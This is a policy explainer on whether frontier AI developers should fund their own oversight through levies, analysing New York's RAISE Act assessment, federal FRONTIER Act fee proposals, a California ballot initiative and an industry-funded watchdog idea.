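# Should frontier AI developers pay levies that fund their own oversight?

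## Who pays for AI oversight, and what a levy is

Oversight of frontier AI is the checking of companies that train the most capable general AI models. US laws call these companies frontier developers and define them as those that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Today, taxpayer-funded government offices do most of the official checking. A levy is a compulsory charge on a defined group of firms, with the proceeds set aside for a stated purpose. An oversight levy would make the developers pay for the checking instead of taxpayers. In January 2027, New York will start charging large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Banks, drug companies and nuclear plant operators have paid towards their own regulation for decades, and their experience is the best available evidence of how such charges turn out.

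### What the overseers do

Much of the work of oversight follows from the duties that laws place on developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and identifies four duties common to all of them. A developer must write a safety framework, setting out the severe harms its models might cause and what it will do about them. It must also publish the framework, sometimes with parts blacked out, assess its models for dangerous capabilities, and put safeguards in place. An overseer then has to read the frameworks and check whether each company follows its own. Many of the nine also require developers to report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York. There is much less agreement about outside evaluation. Illinois requires it, while legislators in New York and California put it in their bills and later removed it.

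Testing models costs more than reading documents because someone has to build the tests. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that makes evaluations, released a chemistry test called DualChem with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government's AI testing office. Experts picked the 600 questions, PhD-level reviewers checked them, and Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the test, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The best models got roughly 67% right. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn the answers to widely shared tests, and their scores then mean little. A government that wants reliable results therefore has to keep paying for new tests.

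The European Union has gone furthest towards inspecting firms. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to demand documents, get access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

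How useful such powers are depends on staffing. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that a federal evaluator examine frontier models before release, with a deadline after which the developer could go ahead regardless. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) pointed out that this requirement would constrain developers only as far as the evaluator's capacity allowed. If the evaluator had too few people to finish on time, the requirement would only delay the release.

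### Who pays now

CAISSI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. Most budget documents use the name CAISI. Developers work with it under voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's main tasks as unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and assessment of foreign AI systems.

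Congress pays for all this by appropriation, meaning money that a legislature grants from general revenue, usually each year. Of the $1.85 billion that NIST received for fiscal year 2026, $10 million went to the centre, according to House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* starts from a slightly higher base of $11 million and asks for $16 million more, with 34 new posts. (NIST's budget officers, Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, gave the new total as $28 million, not $27 million. They seem to have counted an inflation adjustment of $0.9 million, which the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists separately.)

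The request also gives a rough idea of what evaluation costs. NIST expects to publish eight testing reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, which is about $3 million of budget per report either way. This overstates the cost of one evaluation, because the centre also does other work, but it is the right order of magnitude for planning. No post in the request pays more than $169,279 a year, and the centre competes with the developers to hire these scientists.

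CAISI's position is shakier than the request suggests. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described an office without a permanent head that had stopped publishing its research. The centre also has no statute of its own. A House committee advanced a bill in June to put it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

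The British equivalent, the AI Security Institute, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so taxpayers fund it too. It tests leading models before release and lists more than £15 million in research grants. The AP put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would therefore be roughly $80 million.

Staff numbers are the useful measure for the EU AI Office. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The total overstates the number of supervisors, because the European Commission also lists units for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good". Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports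 that the two units that deal with compliance and with the risks of the most advanced models have 71 people, and that about 40 more posts should open in 2027, which would make about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, put the cost of training a single leading model at over $100 million in 2024 and projected $1 billion by 2027. The US centre's entire yearly allocation would have covered about a tenth of one such training run in 2024, and it equals 2% of the lowest annual revenue at which New York counts a developer as large. The sums at issue are small for the firms that would pay an oversight levy, whatever other obstacles it faces.

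Developers already bear some of the costs of oversight. They write the frameworks, give evaluators access to their models and, in Illinois, will have to pay for outside audits. Scale worked on DualChem under a cooperative research agreement, in which a company and a government agency share a project. None of this gives the overseer a predictable budget.

### Four kinds of charge

People use "fee", "levy" and "tax" loosely, but the differences between them determine when the money arrives and how much there is.

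| Kind of charge | What sets the amount | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User fee | The price of a particular government service | A drug company pays the US Food and Drug Administration to review a new medicine |
| Cost-recovery assessment | The overseer's costs, divided among the firms it oversees | New York's assessment on large frontier developers |
| Tax reserved for a purpose | A rate on a product or activity | US taxes on oil and chemicals help pay to clean up toxic waste sites |
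| Producer-responsibility fee | The cost of dealing with a product after its sale | Packaging producers pay by weight for collection and recycling |

A user fee fits the definition of a levy least well, since a firm that never asks for the service never pays. Its revenue rises and falls with the number of requests. Under cost recovery, a government sets charges so that their total equals what the oversight costs. A pro rata assessment then splits that total among firms according to a measure called the fee base, such as each firm's revenue, so if one firm leaves, the others make up the difference. With a reserved tax, the government fixes the rate and takes whatever comes in, which may be more than the programme needs or much less. Producer-responsibility fees often go to a body that the industry itself runs, so the money may never pass through a government account.

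Fines differ from all of these. The AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover, but only after a breach, so it cannot plan its hiring around income from fines.

Some proposed levies on AI companies would not fund oversight. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, called in 2026 for a charge on the revenue of every commercial provider that markets or operates AI models in Europe, including foreign ones. The money would go to a central fund for new content and the cultural sector, and in return developers would be protected from liability for training on openly accessible material. This is closer to a copyright settlement than to a regulator's budget. Proposals to tax AI firms to support workers who lose their jobs would not fund oversight either. Such schemes can still offer lessons on how to define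 a fee base.

### The case for charging developers, and its limits

The moral argument for a levy comes from the principle in pollution law that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. If taxpayers fund the evaluators, the price of an AI product leaves out part of its cost to society, and the developer keeps the difference. This argument is persuasive for testing a developer's own model.

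The argument is less persuasive for CAISSI's other work. In 2026 the centre assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and NIST's budget request lists the analysis of Chinese frontier models as one of the reasons for more money. Under a levy that reached only developers in the United States, those firms would be paying to examine a competitor. Basic work on how to measure dangerous capabilities raises a similar difficulty, because it benefits everyone, including people and companies that pay nothing. Economists call this a public good and usually recommend funding it through general taxation. The case for a levy therefore depends largely on how much of an overseer's work is traceable to particular payers. Where that share is small, a levy for the traceable part and an appropriation for the rest looks fairer than either alone.

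The practical argument for a levy is stable funding, and NIST's recent budgets support it. Congress gave the agency $1.16 billion for fiscal 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. For 2027, the White House asked for $854 million and the House draft proposed $1.3 billion, according to figures Gates and Szakal presented in June. Much of the variation comes from projects that members of Congress add for particular places. Even without those projects, both proposals would have cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%. The White House also proposed ending federal funding for a programme that helps small manufacturers, while the House draft restored the full $175 million. Congress also postpones deadlines. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a September package that extended a major cybersecurity law only to December 11.

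Two things weaken the point. The same unsettled process produced a request to more than double CAISI's funding, so appropriations can rise fast when politicians are worried. A levy also does not automatically escape the yearly appropriations cycle. Under the US Constitution, no money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation, so an agency can spend its fees without yearly approval only if a statute grants standing permission.

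Supporters also say a levy would save taxpayers money. This is currently their weakest reason, because the federal government would save only $10 million a year. The savings would matter more if oversight grew to the size its advocates want.

The usual objection concerning small firms is that fixed costs protect incumbents. A $5 million charge takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 0.05% from one that earns $10 billion. Khan compared the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposal to a tollbooth at the point where a startup tries to enter the frontier tier, and added that their effect depends on where the threshold sits and who pays for compliance. Exempting smaller companies or charging in proportion to revenue answers most of this objection, but an exemption gives a company just below the threshold a reason to stay there.

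### Paying the overseer and owning the overseer

The most serious objection to a levy is that it could make the regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. This could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971, and it explains how capture can happen without bribery. If a rule costs one company $100 million, that company has reason to hire a full-time team of lawyers and lobbyists to fight it. The rule's benefit is spread over the whole population, so no individual gains enough to spend even an afternoon defending it. As a result, regulators hear from the industry every day and seldom from the public. They also rely on the industry for information, and many of them will work there later.

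A levy adds a financial pressure to these, and its strength depends on the terms. Voluntary contributions are the worst arrangement, since a displeased payer can stop. A compulsory charge under a formula in law leaves much less to bargain over, unless the law expires every few years and the regulator has to negotiate the next version with the payers. The number of payers matters too. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, and if five firms paid equal user fees, losing one would cut the income by a fifth. A pooled fund, which collects from many firms and pays the overseers or auditors, is a partial remedy because no firm pays its own examiner directly. However, a fund with five members would separate firms from their examiners less than one with five hundred.

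Tax funding also creates dependence. The AP story on CAISSI, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worried that the centre might alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, though no such case is documented, and others thought the closer link could bring the centre more money. Still, the centre is funded by appropriations, and people are already asking whether it can speak freely. Khan's analysis suggests that a regulator can also be influenced without money, because a body that keeps revising its own standards is open to influence from whichever party knows the technology best, which in this field is the developer. Levy-funded oversight should therefore be compared with existing regulators, which already depend on legislators for their budgets and on companies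 for their knowledge.

### Why a flat charge changes little

Some people want a levy to make developers safer as well as to raise money. Whether it can do so depends on whether the charge moves with the harm. Suppose a developer expects ten serious incidents a year and could reduce them to four by spending $4 million on safeguards. Compare a flat charge of $10 million with a charge of $1 million per incident:

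- Flat charge: $10m before − $10m after − $4m for safeguards = a loss of $4m
- Charge per incident: $10m before − $4m after − $4m for safeguards = a gain of $2m

If this company is careless, it pays $10 million under either charge, but it saves money by being careful only under the charge per incident. In general, a safeguard pays for itself when the number of incidents it prevents, times the rate per incident, exceeds its cost. Under a flat charge, that rate is zero. The economist Arthur Pigou worked out in the 1920s that if the rate equals the damage each extra unit of harm does to other people, a firm that considers only its own finances will take the precautions that are worth taking for everyone. A charge of this type, which is higher for more harmful products and lower for safer ones, is called a modulated fee.

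Packaging can be charged by weight, but frontier AI incidents are harder to define and measure. Two of the dangers that matter most to AI overseers, loss of human control over a system and AI that speeds up its own development, have no agreed method of measurement, as Khan stresses. A charge on reported incidents would also penalize companies for reporting, and overseers learn of many problems only because the company tells them. A modulated fee also brings in less money when it works. In the example, the overseer's income falls from $10 million to $4 million, while its costs may not fall at all. A government that wants steady funding and strong incentives from the same charge will probably have to split it into a fixed part for the budget and a variable part for the incentive.

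Flat charges can still indirectly affect how companies behave, because the money can pay for inspectors and companies act differently when they expect an inspection. The choice of fee base also has side effects. For example, a charge per unit of computing power makes all computing more expensive, whether or not the resulting model is dangerous.

### Four questions for every scheme

It is easy to call a levy a success because it collected what the law said it would. Four questions test more than that.

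- Did it raise enough money for the job the overseer had to do, and not merely more than before?
- Did the payers gain influence over the overseer, whether in negotiations over the fee or in its decisions?
- How did the designers set the charge: who paid, on what fee base, and who could change the rate?
- Did firms behave differently because of it?

The last question is the hardest to answer. Governments tend to introduce a charge and new rules together, so a firm that becomes more careful the next year may be responding to either. The clearest evidence comes from places where the charge changed but the rules did not, or where firms under the same rules paid different rates.

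## New York's charge on large frontier developers

New York has enacted an oversight levy but has not yet collected any money from it. The levy is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. For now, the evidence on the levy consists of the law's text and the past practices of the regulator that will bill developers.

### How the charge entered the law

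The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 contained no such charge. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, aimed it at developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators promised to pass agreed changes to it the following year. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, already described a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), "funded by fees on developers themselves". The promised amending act, S. 8828, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the 2025 text and replaced it. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

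The amendment that created the levy also brought the law closer to SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which has no levy. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a revenue test replaced the computing-based test for who counts as a large developer, which narrowed the group. Fewer companies will therefore pay the levy, and a well-funded company with no revenue could spend billions on training without owing it.

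New York probably ended up with a levy because of the regulator it chose. California gave oversight to its Office of Emergency Services, as the law firm Jones Walker notes, while New York picked a financial regulator that already bills the companies it supervises. The RAISE Act's wording supports this explanation, because it shares the phrase "operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs" with Section 206 of New York's Financial Services Law, which governs those older bills. A regulator that bills developers also needs a register of them and direct power to write rules. New York added both and California has neither, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

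### What section 1428 requires

Section 1428, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), contains the levy. It applies to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and is "paying the required share". Deploying includes making a model available for others to use, so a large frontier developer based in San Francisco that sells access to New Yorkers has to file a statement and pay.

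The short disclosure statement gives the company's names, main address, New York offices and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must list every owner of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will let outsiders count the payers.

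One sentence of the law requires DFS to assess large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the cost of administering it. Direct costs would include the salaries of the people who read incident reports, and indirect costs would include part of the department's rent, computers and management. If the AI staff cost $4 million and the department added 50% for overheads, developers would split $6 million.

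The penalties are small. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or fails to correct false information. That is $365,000 for a full year, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue that qualifies a developer as large. For late payment, the office can instead charge "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which is ambiguous. It could mean just the unpaid bill, in which case a company loses nothing by waiting, since the section adds no interest. It could also mean a charge on top of the bill, so that a company that doesn't pay owes double. The second reading seems better, because these penalties are "in addition to" any other liability under the law.

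The attorney general can seek much larger sums, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those penalties cover missing or false documents, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework, but not non-payment. Operating without paying is still unlawful, so the attorney general might use her general power to ask a court to stop a business's repeated illegal conduct. Section 1428 does not itself let her office shut a model off.

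### Pro rata to what?

The biggest gap in section 1428 is that it doesn't specify a fee base, the measure used to set each company's share. That measure could be worldwide revenue, AI revenue, sales in New York, computing power or the number of models, or each company could pay the same amount. The choice could change a company's bill several-fold.

New York's legislature was more careful with the other industries that DFS supervises. Section 206 of the Financial Services Law charges insurers in proportion to the premiums they collect on policies covering people and property in New York, so an insurer with 4% of those premiums pays 4% of the cost of regulating insurance. For banks, the legislature left the proportions to the superintendent, the head of DFS, as long as they are "just and reasonable". The department's regulations base each bank's share on both the hours staff spend supervising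 it and the size of its assets. Insurers and banks both pay estimated instalments during the year and settle the difference once the department knows its actual costs.

Virtual-currency firms are the closest precedent, as another new industry that DFS took on before it had a way to charge for the work. DFS created their licence in 2015, but the legislature did not let it bill licence holders for its operating costs until 2022. DFS finished the billing rule about a year later, in April 2023. At the same pace, a rule for AI developers would arrive in spring 2027, a few months after the law takes effect.

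DFS will therefore probably fill the gap with a regulation, and the office has a general power to write rules under the Act. Neither existing model would be easy to apply to AI developers. New York premiums are easy to count because every policy covers a person or property in a known place, whereas an AI company may sell access to a software firm in Texas whose own customers are in Buffalo. Total revenue is easier to find, but at a company like Google most of it comes from advertising. The bank method requires a record of supervisory hours, which a new office does not have. The disclosure statement is not much help either, because the items listed in the law include no revenue or computing figures, although the office can ask for more.

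The missing base also gives an AI developer that thinks its share is unfair something to challenge in court, because it could argue that the legislature never chose a formula. An insurer can only argue about whether DFS applied the existing formula correctly.

### Which costs the developers will cover

The levy pays for "administering the obligations imposed by this article", and lawyers already differ on how much that includes. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the assessment as covering the department's cost of administering the disclosure obligations. That cost would be very low, since a handful of companies will file a short form every two years. But "this article" is the whole RAISE Act, and section 1428 is only one part of it, so the wording better supports a levy that covers the cost of administering the whole act.

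On that reading, large developers pay for everything the office does under the Act. It has to run a system for reporting critical safety incidents and review the reports that developers send. It also receives summaries, normally every three months, of how large developers assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. From January 2028 it must publish an annual report, and it can write further reporting rules. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing but must also report critical incidents, so the large ones will cover the cost of reviewing those reports.

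Other parts of New York's AI oversight probably fall outside the levy. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from James's office, would lead the unit and that hiring was under way. The article gives no source of funding. DFS, not the attorney general, sends the bills, and suing a company is hard to describe as administering an obligation. The unit will also assist other investigators and develop policy proposals, and that work would be harder still to charge to AI developers under this law.

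On November 10, Hochul announced a state centre that would test frontier systems independently, do research and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The RAISE Act requires developers to describe and summarise their own risk assessments, but it does not require the state to test anything. Unless the law changes, it is also difficult to see how DFS could add the centre's costs to the assessment. Testing is the expensive part of oversight, so New York's levy may end up paying only for less expensive work.

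### Where things stood in early December 2026

The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, became deputy director in September. He is a technology lawyer who was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register.

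Neither that story nor the EconoTimes article gives a budget for DIGIT, and DFS does not appear to have proposed a rule for dividing the costs. Companies are therefore registering without knowing how much they will owe or how it will be calculated. They cannot pay "the required share" until it is set, so compliance in the first weeks of 2027 will probably mean filing the statement and waiting for a bill.

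Until AI developers start paying, others are covering the start-up costs of the AI office, possibly banks and insurers. Section 206 lets DFS spread expenses that do not belong to a single industry across both groups, and on its face that could include these costs. This would be an odd result for a law meant to make AI developers pay for their own oversight, though it would probably be temporary.

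The federal government could also interfere. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. After Gilman's appointment, a White House official told Newsday that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. If a court blocked the whole RAISE Act, the levy would disappear along with the duties it pays for. But the amending act provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so a narrower ruling could leave DIGIT with all its work but without the levy that funds it.

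### The proposed RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much more ambitious bill at the end of October. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes its main provisions. State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated. DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

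It is unclear whether the bill would change the assessment, and it may not need to. Section 1428 has no cap and covers the cost of the whole article, so if legislators put the new duties in the same article, developers' assessments would automatically include the cost of licensing examiners and setting computing limits. The examiners' own fees are a separate matter, and much would depend on who hired them.

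The bill could, however, subject some companies to the state's strictest rules while their competitors pay for the oversight. It would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, partly to reach well-funded ones that have not released a product. Those companies could avoid the assessment if it still fell only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

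### Money, influence and behaviour

On paper, New York's levy should raise enough for whatever DIGIT does, because the charge follows the office's cost. Legislators will still decide how large the office is, because New York's constitution, like the federal one, requires an appropriation before the state spends money, and section 1428 creates no separate fund that DIGIT could draw on freely. The levy makes a bigger DIGIT easier to approve, since it would cost taxpayers little or nothing. The companies could easily afford one. If DIGIT cost $10 million a year, the same as the federal testing centre's 2026 allocation, and five companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4% of the lowest qualifying revenue.

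The design protects the office fairly well from pressure by its payers. They cannot lawfully withhold money, and the charge has no expiry date, so DFS will not have to bargain over its renewal. The weak point is the missing fee base, which DFS will have to settle by rulemaking. Almost everyone with a reason to comment will be a payer, and each company will favour the base that suits it. The dispute will be about money rather than safety standards, but the new office will have it in its first year with the companies it supervises. It should help that DFS supervises about 3,000 other firms and does not depend on AI companies for its survival, although DIGIT itself might have only about five payers.

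The charge gives developers little reason to be safer, because the amount they pay doesn't depend on how safe they are. It may even spread the cost of one company's carelessness across the others. Suppose one company has an incident that takes $500,000 of staff time to review. If five companies share costs equally, the one responsible pays $100,000 and its competitors pay the other $400,000. Charging for supervisory hours, as DFS does with banks, would make the company that caused the work pay more of the bill, but it would also discourage reporting, as a charge per incident would.

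If developers become more careful in 2027, the attorney general's penalties and the duty to publish and follow a framework are more likely causes than the levy. Comparing New York with California will not isolate the levy's effect, because most companies that pay New York's levy will be subject to both states' laws.

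## Fee proposals in Congress and California

A bill before Congress would override most of New York's AI law and replace its levy with a much smaller federal fee. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. Its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft with a far broader fee and an authorised budget of $100 million a year.

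### A federal fee for registration only

The fee is in section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the bill, a large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying the fee. The statement is very similar to New York's, but companies would renew it every year instead of every two years.

The federal drafters seem to have started from New York's section 1428 and changed the wording that determines how much money the fee raises. New York's charge covers the whole RAISE Act, while the federal fee must be "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection", and that subsection covers only registration.

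Registering a handful of companies is cheap. Suppose it takes two employees at $200,000 each, and overheads add 50%. The total is $600,000, or $120,000 each for five companies. The same office would have much more expensive duties outside the subsection:

- It would write three sets of regulations within 180 days. One sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks, another covers the licensing of independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that check developers' safety practices, and the third defines which changes to a model or framework count as significant.
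- It would run a confidential channel for incident reports and review every report that a developer files.
- It would receive summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from large developers' internal use of their own models.
- It would license IVOs, revoke licences, order extra assessments and settle disputes about what companies black out in published reports.
- It would advise the Secretary of Commerce on emergency orders to suspend a dangerous model.

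The bill contains no other fee and no appropriation, so developers would not pay the government for any of this work. The regulations are due six months after the bill becomes law, but no developer would owe a fee until at least a year after. Even a fee that covered the whole act would therefore come too late to pay for writing the regulations.

Under the federal bill, a company counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending count as "very large" and must hire an IVO. New York's threshold depends only on revenue, so a heavily funded laboratory that sells little would owe the federal fee but nothing to New York. A laboratory with no revenue would owe neither. The official in charge could raise the federal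 thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so regulation could only reduce the number of companies that pay.

The penalty for not registering, filing false information or paying late is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's rate for filing failures. A company that ignored a fee of about $120,000 would owe more than that in penalties within two weeks. The federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports, would have to sue to collect.

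### An office with no budget

Critics of the bill object that it barely creates the office that would carry it out. Only one sentence, in the list of definitions, establishes the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by providing for the Secretary to appoint someone. No section sets up an office or gives it hiring powers, and the bill never mentions CAISI, the government's existing AI testing centre. The appointment is also unusual, because the President nominates Commerce's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the registration duty but does not mention the fee or the source of the new office's budget.

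The criticism is fair, though some of the gaps are easy to fix. Congress can appropriate money for an office that no earlier law has authorised, and committees often add missing provisions. Obernolte also sponsored the CAISI bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June, as Roll Call reported. He may have left the money to that bill because the Science Committee oversees NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But that would fund CAISI, and the FRONTIER Act gives the work to the Under Secretary. The Secretary could lend the Under Secretary some of CAISI's staff, but that would leave fewer people for CAISI's own testing.

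The gap matters more because Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. New York's levy would then have little left to pay for. Developers would pay for a federal register instead, and taxpayers would again pay for the rest of the oversight.

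None of these proposals is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 expires and would have to be reintroduced.

### The broader fee in the June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan released that 269-page discussion draft on June 4 to gather comments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft gives the main oversight role to CAISI (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Its funding terms differ from the FRONTIER Act's on almost every point.

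| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised budget | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 | None |
| Is the fee compulsory? | No, CAISI's director "may" charge it | Yes |
| Payers | Large frontier developers (over $500 million in annual revenue) and licensed IVOs | Large frontier developers |
| Costs the fee can recover | CAISI's costs under the draft's frontier AI sections | Registration |
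| Where the money goes | A separate Treasury account that CAISI can spend from without further approval | Not specified |
| Pay for technical experts | Up to the Vice President's salary, roughly $290,000 | No special provision |
| Expiry | Three years after enactment | None |

The $100 million is ten times CAISI's allocation for 2026 and nearly four times what the White House requested for 2027. Congress could have appropriated much less, but the figure is the best evidence of what the sponsors thought the job would cost. However, the draft lists more duties for CAISI than for the Under Secretary. The pay provision could matter as much as the total, since the maximum salary is far above that of the best-paid post in CAISI's 2027 request.

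The fee clause may be too generous to the centre. It would let CAISI charge developers for everything on its list, including evaluating foreign competitors' systems, finding ways to detect AI-generated content and compiling a list of high-priority occupations for training. Developers could reasonably object to paying for the last. The fees could not exceed costs, but the draft does not specify a fee base or explain how the fees would interact with the $100 million. If the centre recovered that whole sum equally from five developers, each would pay $20 million, or 4% of revenue for a company just over the threshold. With fees that large, the choice of fee base would matter far more than it does for New York's small office.

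Charging IVOs as well would do little to spread the cost. Developers would be their customers, so IVOs would probably pass much of the charge on to them through higher prices.

The expiry date is also a problem because it applies to the whole section that sets up CAISI, including the fee and the account. The centre would need a new law every three years, and the fee would come up for negotiation with its payers each time, unlike New York's permanent levy.

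### California's ballot initiative

A ballot initiative filed as number 25-0034 proposed an oversight levy for California. According to *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), a review by nonpartisan budget analysts at the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the measure would create a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. The commission would certify companies' harm-prevention plans each year, hire technical experts, investigate, and issue emergency orders. In limited circumstances, it could also delay a company's plans to expand the capabilities of its AI. The analysts thought the measure would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year.

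Companies would first pay a registration fee, tiered by their California revenue. After that they would pay an annual assessment of up to 0.5% of that revenue or, in some cases, an amount based on their spending on AI research in the state. The money would go into a fund reserved for administering the measure. If registration fees did not cover the cost of setting up the commission, the state could advance it up to $10 million, which the commission would repay with interest within three years of the first annual assessments. New York's legislators and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors do not appear to have considered how to cover costs before the first bills go out.

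The maximum rate of 0.5% looks high enough to raise $30 million, which would require the companies to have $6 billion in combined California revenue. Google alone would probably exceed that if the measure counted all revenue, not just AI revenue. The maximum rate also means that a company with $1 billion in California revenue would owe at most $5 million a year under the revenue formula.

The measure would apply only to companies that do substantial AI research and development in California, so a company could avoid it by moving its laboratories. The analysts noted that companies might change their research or investment decisions in response, which would affect state and local tax revenue, but they considered the outcome uncertain. A 0.5% charge seems unlikely to make a company move its laboratories, but some of the other provisions might, including fines of up to 20% of California revenue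 and personal liability for executives.

Those fines are the other weak point, because they would go into the same fund. A 20% fine on a company with $1 billion in California revenue would be $200 million, enough to cover the commission's likely budget for several years. The commission would be deciding whether to impose fines that fund its own work, and any company it fined would point that out in court. Sending the fines to the state's general budget would remove this conflict of interest without reducing the deterrent.

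The analysts review an initiative before its backers can start collecting signatures to put it on the ballot. California has no such commission today.

### An industry-funded watchdog

The clearest offer to pay from a leading developer came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he proposed, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that the United States set up a standards body to test frontier models. He wrote that the body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to pay for excellent researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

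Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. Passing the tests would become a legal requirement once the tests had proved reliable. Models would be classed as frontier models by their test results rather than by a computing threshold, and the framework could cover foreign and freely downloadable models. Hassabis did not explain how the body would set companies' contributions or whether a company could refuse to pay. If contributions were also voluntary, the body would rely in its first years on the willingness of the companies it was testing to pay. He also suggested developing the early tests in consultation with those companies.

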